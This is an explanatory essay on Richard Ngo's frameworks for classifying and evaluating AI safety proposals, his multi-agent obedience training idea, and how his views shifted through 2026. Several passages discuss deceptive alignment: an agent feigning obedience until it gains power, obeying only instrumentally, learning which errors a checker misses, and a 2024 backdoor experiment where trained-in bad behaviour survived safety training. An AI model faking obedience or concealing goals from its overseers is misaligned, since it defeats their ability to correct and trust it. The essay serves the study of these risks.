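The opponent could also cause problems. Hubinger wants STEM AI to avoid modelling humans partly because modelling any agent may make a system more like an agent. A generator that learns which errors its checker misses is modelling an agent and practising a simple kind of deception. A formal proof checker avoids most of this, because it has no opinions to manipulate and, unless it contains a bug, doesn't miss errors. The safest version of Ngo's idea is therefore probably one that uses a fixed piece of software as the opponent, though that version is barely adversarial.

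### How much a proposal helps, and when

Having a way to generate proposals makes it more important to choose between them. One could simply estimate each proposal's overall probability of working. Ngo thought this could mislead, because too little was known about how AGI would be developed and which safety problems would come up. He preferred to ask how much a proposal would help under certain assumptions about those things, and then how likely the assumptions are. He didn't write this as a formula, but it amounts to:

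value of a proposal = sum over all paths of (probability of the path × benefit of the proposal on that path)

A path here is one possible way AGI could be built. The paths must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. If the benefit is the chance of averting a catastrophe, the sum is the overall probability of working, so in principle both methods give the same answer. But splitting up the estimate lets people see where they disagree. Two researchers might both give a plan a 10% chance, one because she thinks it would help a little on any path, and the other because he thinks it would work very well on an unlikely path.

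Ngo also thought that evaluating proposals this way might encourage people to specialise in one path, and that specialising would become more worthwhile as the field grew. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four equally likely paths. A generalist proposal has a 0.10 chance of averting catastrophe on every path, while a specialist proposal has a 0.30 chance on one path and no chance on the others.

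| Proposals pursued | If similar work duplicates | If chances are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One specialist | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Four generalists | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Four specialists, one per path | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a field can pursue only one proposal, it should choose a generalist, which has a 0.10 chance of success, over a specialist, which has a 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 chance. Four specialists together have a 0.30 chance, because exactly one will be relevant whichever path occurs. Four generalists are no better than one if they all succeed or fail for the same reasons. If their chances are independent, however, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is higher than the specialists' 0.30.

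With these numbers, Ngo's case for specialising depends on duplication. Growth alone doesn't favour specialising, because eight independent generalists would still beat eight independent specialists spread evenly over the paths, by 0.57 to 0.51. The result is sensitive to the numbers. If each specialist had a 0.35 chance on its own path, four of them would narrowly beat four independent generalists.

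Hubinger's list suggests there would be a lot of duplication. All three robustness techniques rely on transparency tools, so if a deceptive model can fool those tools, many of the proposals are likely to fail together. This favours Ngo's view, but the specialists would have to coordinate. If all four chose the same path, they would score at most 0.19, even with independent chances.

### Training stories

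In 2021, Hubinger introduced training stories as a different way to evaluate proposals, partly because his original four criteria didn't suit all of them. A training story consists of a training goal, which describes the model the developers hope to get and why it would be safe and useful, and a training rationale, which explains why the training should produce that model. The goal has to describe how the model works inside, not just what it does.

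Suppose a team trains a network to recognise cats and hopes that it will use the same visual cues as people. If it relies on quite different cues, the team's story about how it works was wrong, even if it labels every test picture correctly. This matters because the team based its expectations about new pictures on that story.

Hubinger then asks whether every model that fits the goal would be good for the world, whether such a model could compete with others, whether the training would produce it, and whether a developer could afford to train it this way. These questions are fairer to microscope AI, which did badly on outer alignment. Its goal is a model that only predicts, using concepts people can understand, and the evaluator can ask directly whether that is safe and whether training would achieve it. Multi-agent training does less well because its supporters can describe the cooperative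 behaviour they want, but it is much harder to say what would happen inside an agent that stays cooperative after training.

Hubinger's training stories rely mostly on assumptions about one training process, such as whether it favours simple models, while Ngo's rule relies on assumptions about how the world develops AGI. Someone using Ngo's rule could use a training story to estimate how much a proposal would help on a given path, but would need another way to estimate how likely that path is. Hubinger also wanted to know how badly a plan would fail if one of its assumptions were slightly wrong, which a single probability for each path tends to hide.

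Almost two years after Ngo published his post, a reader called it "really interesting and innovative" and was surprised that it had only one pingback (a link from another post) and a few comments. The reader wondered whether another framework had replaced it. Training stories were the closest candidate, but the reader pointed out that they are for evaluating proposals, not for placing them along a consistent set of dimensions. Later researchers don't appear to have adopted the six axes. Sheth and her co-authors build on Ecoffet's paper, and Anthropic sorts its recommendations by problem instead of comparing complete plans.

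## The path Ngo chose for his own research

In July 2020 Ngo remarked in a forum discussion that there wasn't enough work on safety techniques for specific paths to AGI. He tried to supply some in much of his writing that year. He assumed that AGI would come from training many agents together in a rich simulated world, and asked how to make that safe. On his axes, such training is strongly adversarial and environment-dependent, with little supervision or structure.

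### Teaching obedience in a simulated world

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) begins with the problem of what to train an AGI on. It would need a sequence of tasks that builds general skills, which may be very difficult to design by hand. Self-play is one way to avoid this difficulty. For example, a Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. When many agents share a large environment, each agent's progress creates new problems for the others, which the researcher Joel Leibo and his colleagues call a multi-agent autocurriculum. Ngo takes this idea seriously mainly because human intelligence seems to have evolved in a similar way.

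Suppose the trainers reward agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. The trainers want those skills rather than the food, but the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly. Ngo therefore expects trainers to choose rewards that matter little in themselves but encourage competition and cooperation. The agents' motives will then depend more on how they interact than on the details of the reward.

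This makes ordinary supervision difficult. Researchers usually present amplification, reward modelling and debate as ways to get a model to do a task well. It isn't clear what doing well would mean in the simulated world, because the tasks there are only exercises.

After this long pretraining, the agents would need only a little fine-tuning (further training on real jobs), just as people can learn in a few years to do work that evolution never selected them for. Ngo imagines an agent that has learned to hoard resources and must then learn to run a company without hoarding. It could give up the goal, or realise that the best way to achieve it is to pretend to obey until it has more power. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive to its trainers. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while the first requires removing a goal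 that training has reinforced for a very long time.

Ngo therefore proposes to supervise pretraining and use it to shape the agents' motives. Humans or their avatars would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience reliably earns the reward. Some could even be for things nobody would want an AI to do in real life. Ngo uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. The plan depends on agents carrying the motive to obey over to real tasks, and he thinks any competitive safety proposal will probably have to rely on this kind of generalisation.

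Hubinger objected in the comments that the chief executive story applies to obedience too. Agents that already want to survive and gather resources may learn that following instructions helps them do both. He saw this as the general inner alignment problem, not a flaw specific to Ngo's plan. Ngo agreed this was a concern but hoped that timing would make a big difference. He compared fine-tuning to introducing a new task 99% of the way through training, and obedience training to introducing one after 20%. He added that trainers can write instructions that push against the agents' existing motives, which is much harder to do with a chief executive's job.

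The timing argument works only if motives are still easy to change a fifth of the way through, and Ngo gives no evidence that they are. The conflicting instructions may also help less than he hoped. An agent that obeys in order to survive will give up its food on command as long as disobeying would harm it more, so the trainers would see the same behaviour from it as from a sincerely obedient agent.

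Another reader pointed out a problem that arises only with many agents. If every agent obeys a voice from the sky, one of them can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar format, and after release they might distrust genuine instructions for the same reason.

### Eight claims

*Multi-agent safety* is the first of six posts in Ngo's *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence about giving agents safer motivations without having to specify them precisely. The other five posts cover selection for obedience, graded curricula, AGIs as collectives, sandboxing and modularity. "A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI" is not part of the sequence. Ngo describes all the techniques in the sequence as speculative brainstorming and says he isn't confident in any of them as a research direction.

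In January 2021, Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* separated arguments that people often conflated. Four of the claims are about multi-agent training: that it is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, that it is one of the most dangerous, that standard safety techniques won't work for it, and that it makes new ones possible. The other four are about what happens after release: that the first AGIs will enter a world that already has many AIs nearly as good, that people will run them as collectives of many copies, that poor coordination between AGIs could threaten humanity's existence, and that conflict between them could cause suffering on a large scale.

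Ngo thought all eight deserved investigation but did not believe all of them as stated. In particular, he had seen little compelling explanation of how a catastrophe would result from many AIs, each aligned with its own user. The usual analogy was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing trading algorithms helped to cause.

The claim about danger rests on the idea that competition made humans deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power. A reader replied that honesty arose the same way. Another reader answered that honesty evolved because it helped people within a group, so agents that train together might become honest with each other and still deceive humans. Hubinger had a similar worry about his first proposal.

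By 2022 Ngo put less weight on groups of agents. He told AXRP that people should first solve alignment for a single agent, "without relying on any messy multi-agent dynamics to make things go well". He was talking mainly about AGIs in use, so this doesn't contradict his claims about training. But when asked which features of current AI would last until AGI, he named neural networks, reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning (learning to predict parts of the data), and did not mention simulated societies.

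### Hard paths and easy paths

Ngo's interest in simulated worlds makes most sense if ordinary training data will not produce AGI. He explored this possibility in July 2020, calling it the hard paths hypothesis.

We can picture every network that a method could produce as a point on a landscape, where height is the network's error on the training task and training moves downhill. Whether an environment favours AGI depends on how much lower the generally intelligent networks lie than the rest, and on whether the downhill steps lead towards them or into a nearer hollow where a narrow trick works well. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments are favourable in both respects, and the hard paths hypothesis is that few are.

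The history of AI gives the hard paths hypothesis some support. Researchers once expected that chess, Go or StarCraft would require general intelligence, but each time they got a program that was good at one game. Evolution seems to be evidence against the hypothesis, since it produced general intelligence without a designer. Ngo replies that only a generally intelligent species could consider the hypothesis, so its members will always find that their own environment was good enough to produce general intelligence. Our existence shows that such environments are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

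He also lists features of human prehistory that may have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If intelligence needed most of these at once, designing a suitable environment will be hard. To test this intuition, he imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and waiting a hundred million years. He expects that most species still wouldn't learn to do advanced mathematics. He concedes that even this comparison is biased, because other animals share much of our evolutionary history.

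One reader thought environments were nowhere near the main obstacle, arguing that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator and that collecting the text was not the hard part of building GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Ngo answered that what mattered was whether better environments would bring the field much closer to AGI. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power. He accepted that his case was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades, and that GPT-3 had made the environment seem less important than he had thought. But he still found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced systems that could reason well.

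### How the bet has fared

Language models advanced first, but DeepMind had focused on other approaches. In Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026), an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Ngo recalled that the company did little language work while he was there. Its leaders believed that intelligence needed "grounded, embodied data", and its multi-agent team hoped to use self-play, which had worked for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, in more complex worlds.

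Some people at DeepMind saw it differently. In *What just happened?* (2026), part of a series on the history of alignment research, Ngo recalls a talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019. Leike argued that AGI was about six years away because existing methods would keep improving with scale. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic, apart from its co-founder Shane Legg. Ngo now considers the idea of "prosaic AGI" vindicated. The term is Christiano's name for AGI that requires no fundamentally new insight into intelligence.

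The two-stage training scheme in *Multi-agent safety*, long pretraining for general skills and then brief fine-tuning for useful work, has held up well. Ngo expected it to fit most ways of building AGI, and he thought GPT-3 came closest to it at the time. Developers later trained language models this way, but they used human writing in place of a large group of agents, perhaps because human writing already records a great deal of competition and cooperation.

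Purpose-built environments became important later, mostly in the second stage. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo on the forum LessWrong, describes a wave of reinforcement learning on language models after 2024. It also lists training environments among the things an AI company needs, along with computing power, talent and money. That list shows demand for environments but not how much progress they cause.

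In both DeepSeek's proof system and MINIMO, the training material gets harder as the system improves, as in an autocurriculum. But only DeepSeek's system, which started from a general language model, has reached competition level. The two differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they suggest that a good environment supplements pretraining more than it replaces it.

A sceptic could give the environment even less credit, because DeepSeek's competition results do not separate what the model gained from practising proofs from what it could already do. Competition mathematics might also turn out to be like Go, another hard task that a system can master without becoming generally intelligent. This is Ngo's own argument from 2020, and it is a reason not to read too much into success in any single environment.

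Human feedback, which Ngo listed in 2020 as one possible ingredient of an easy path, made models much more useful to people. In *What just happened?* he cites OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, to answers from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison measured people's preferences rather than general intelligence, but it shows that a change in training can matter more than a hundredfold difference in size.

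Ngo now thinks autonomy and robustness are the abilities taking longest to develop. He told Hsu that an AI running a company would have to act well for months while very intelligent people tried to cheat it. He expects AI to handle gradually longer tasks over the next 10 or 15 years. Competing with rivals seems a natural way for an AI to learn to resist being cheated, so multi-agent training may yet matter more than it has so far, though Ngo did not make that argument in the interview.

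### From rewards to subagents

Ngo's September 2020 report, "AGI safety from first principles", was already less tied to one path. He told AXRP that he wrote it because few explanations of the alignment problem were short, convincing and written for people who knew machine learning. In it he considers both a single AGI and a collective, and treats transparency as an important part of alignment. By 2022 he doubted that interpretability research could keep up with the growth of the largest models. He focused on the possibility that alignment would be easy enough to achieve without that research, because he thought work on that case was most tractable.

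In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann replaced the simulated world with the training method that companies were using. They assumed that developers pretrain one large model and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model may then learn unwanted goals in three ways. Its supervisors may consistently reward the wrong thing, such as convincing answers over true ones. It may learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Or it may learn a goal that only tends to coincide with reward. Many tasks require resources, so a model could come to want resources for their own sake, as the hoarding agent did, even if it never had a rival.

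On Ngo's axes, this moves the main worry from the environment to the supervisor. The argument concerns one model and the people who rate it, so the adversarial and structured axes have almost no role. The environment still matters, but mainly as a source of misleading correlations.

The chief executive's false obedience reappears in this paper as deceptive alignment. A model with an unwanted long-term goal has reason to earn high rewards, because they make people more likely to trust and release it and make training less likely to change its goal. Hubinger raised the same objection in 2020, that an agent may obey only as a means to another end, and the paper treats it as central to the problem.

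Later revisions of the paper add some evidence. A model can fake obedience in training only if it can tell that it is in training, and one version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others taught language models to behave well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This supports Ngo's claim that fine-tuning may fail to remove a motive, but it does not show that such motives arise by themselves, because the researchers deliberately trained this one into the models.

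His hope that obedience would generalise has some support too. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. But a model that obeyed only as a means to another goal would presumably do the same.

Since leaving OpenAI, Ngo has returned to studying groups of agents, this time inside a single mind. He told Hsu that he thinks of himself as made up of subagents with different goals, and that this is why he sometimes procrastinates instead of going to bed. He sees possible signs of similar conflicts in AI, since training a model towards one set of values can make it easier to bring out the opposite set. He hopes to find a theory that applies equally well to subagents, people, companies and countries.

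Part of the difficulty is how several agents can merge into one. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible, and the merged agent maximises a weighted average of what they want. If x is Alice's share and w is the weight on her interests, it maximises

w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x)

When w is above one half, Alice gets the whole cake, and when it is below, Bob does. At exactly one half, every division is equally good, so no weight makes the agent prefer an even split. Ngo therefore looks for decision procedures that each member does best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

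If Ngo finds such a theory, he wants to search neural networks for the patterns it predicts, map the motives of each subagent, and watch for signs of lying. The theory is still unfinished. The plan depends heavily on interpretability, which in 2022 he had hoped to do without. The other axes barely apply here, because he is no longer proposing a way to train a model.

*Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, lists Ngo among several people who study alignment above and below the level of the individual AI, and estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers. One reader of his plan expected current networks to be too messy to contain neat subagents. Another reader, commenting on an earlier post in the *What just happened?* series, doubted that intelligence could have a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo replied that physics and biology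 had also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. Those examples show that a simple theory can appear where nobody expects one, but both come from fields where someone did find such a theory.

Ngo has also become more critical of the methods on Hubinger's list. He now broadly agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between its subagents. More broadly, he criticizes researchers who justify their work by its expected effects. There are so many possible futures, he argues, that people can easily find one in which the work they already want to do looks valuable. His 2020 rule for evaluating proposals is open to the same abuse because it relies on guesses about which path the world will take.
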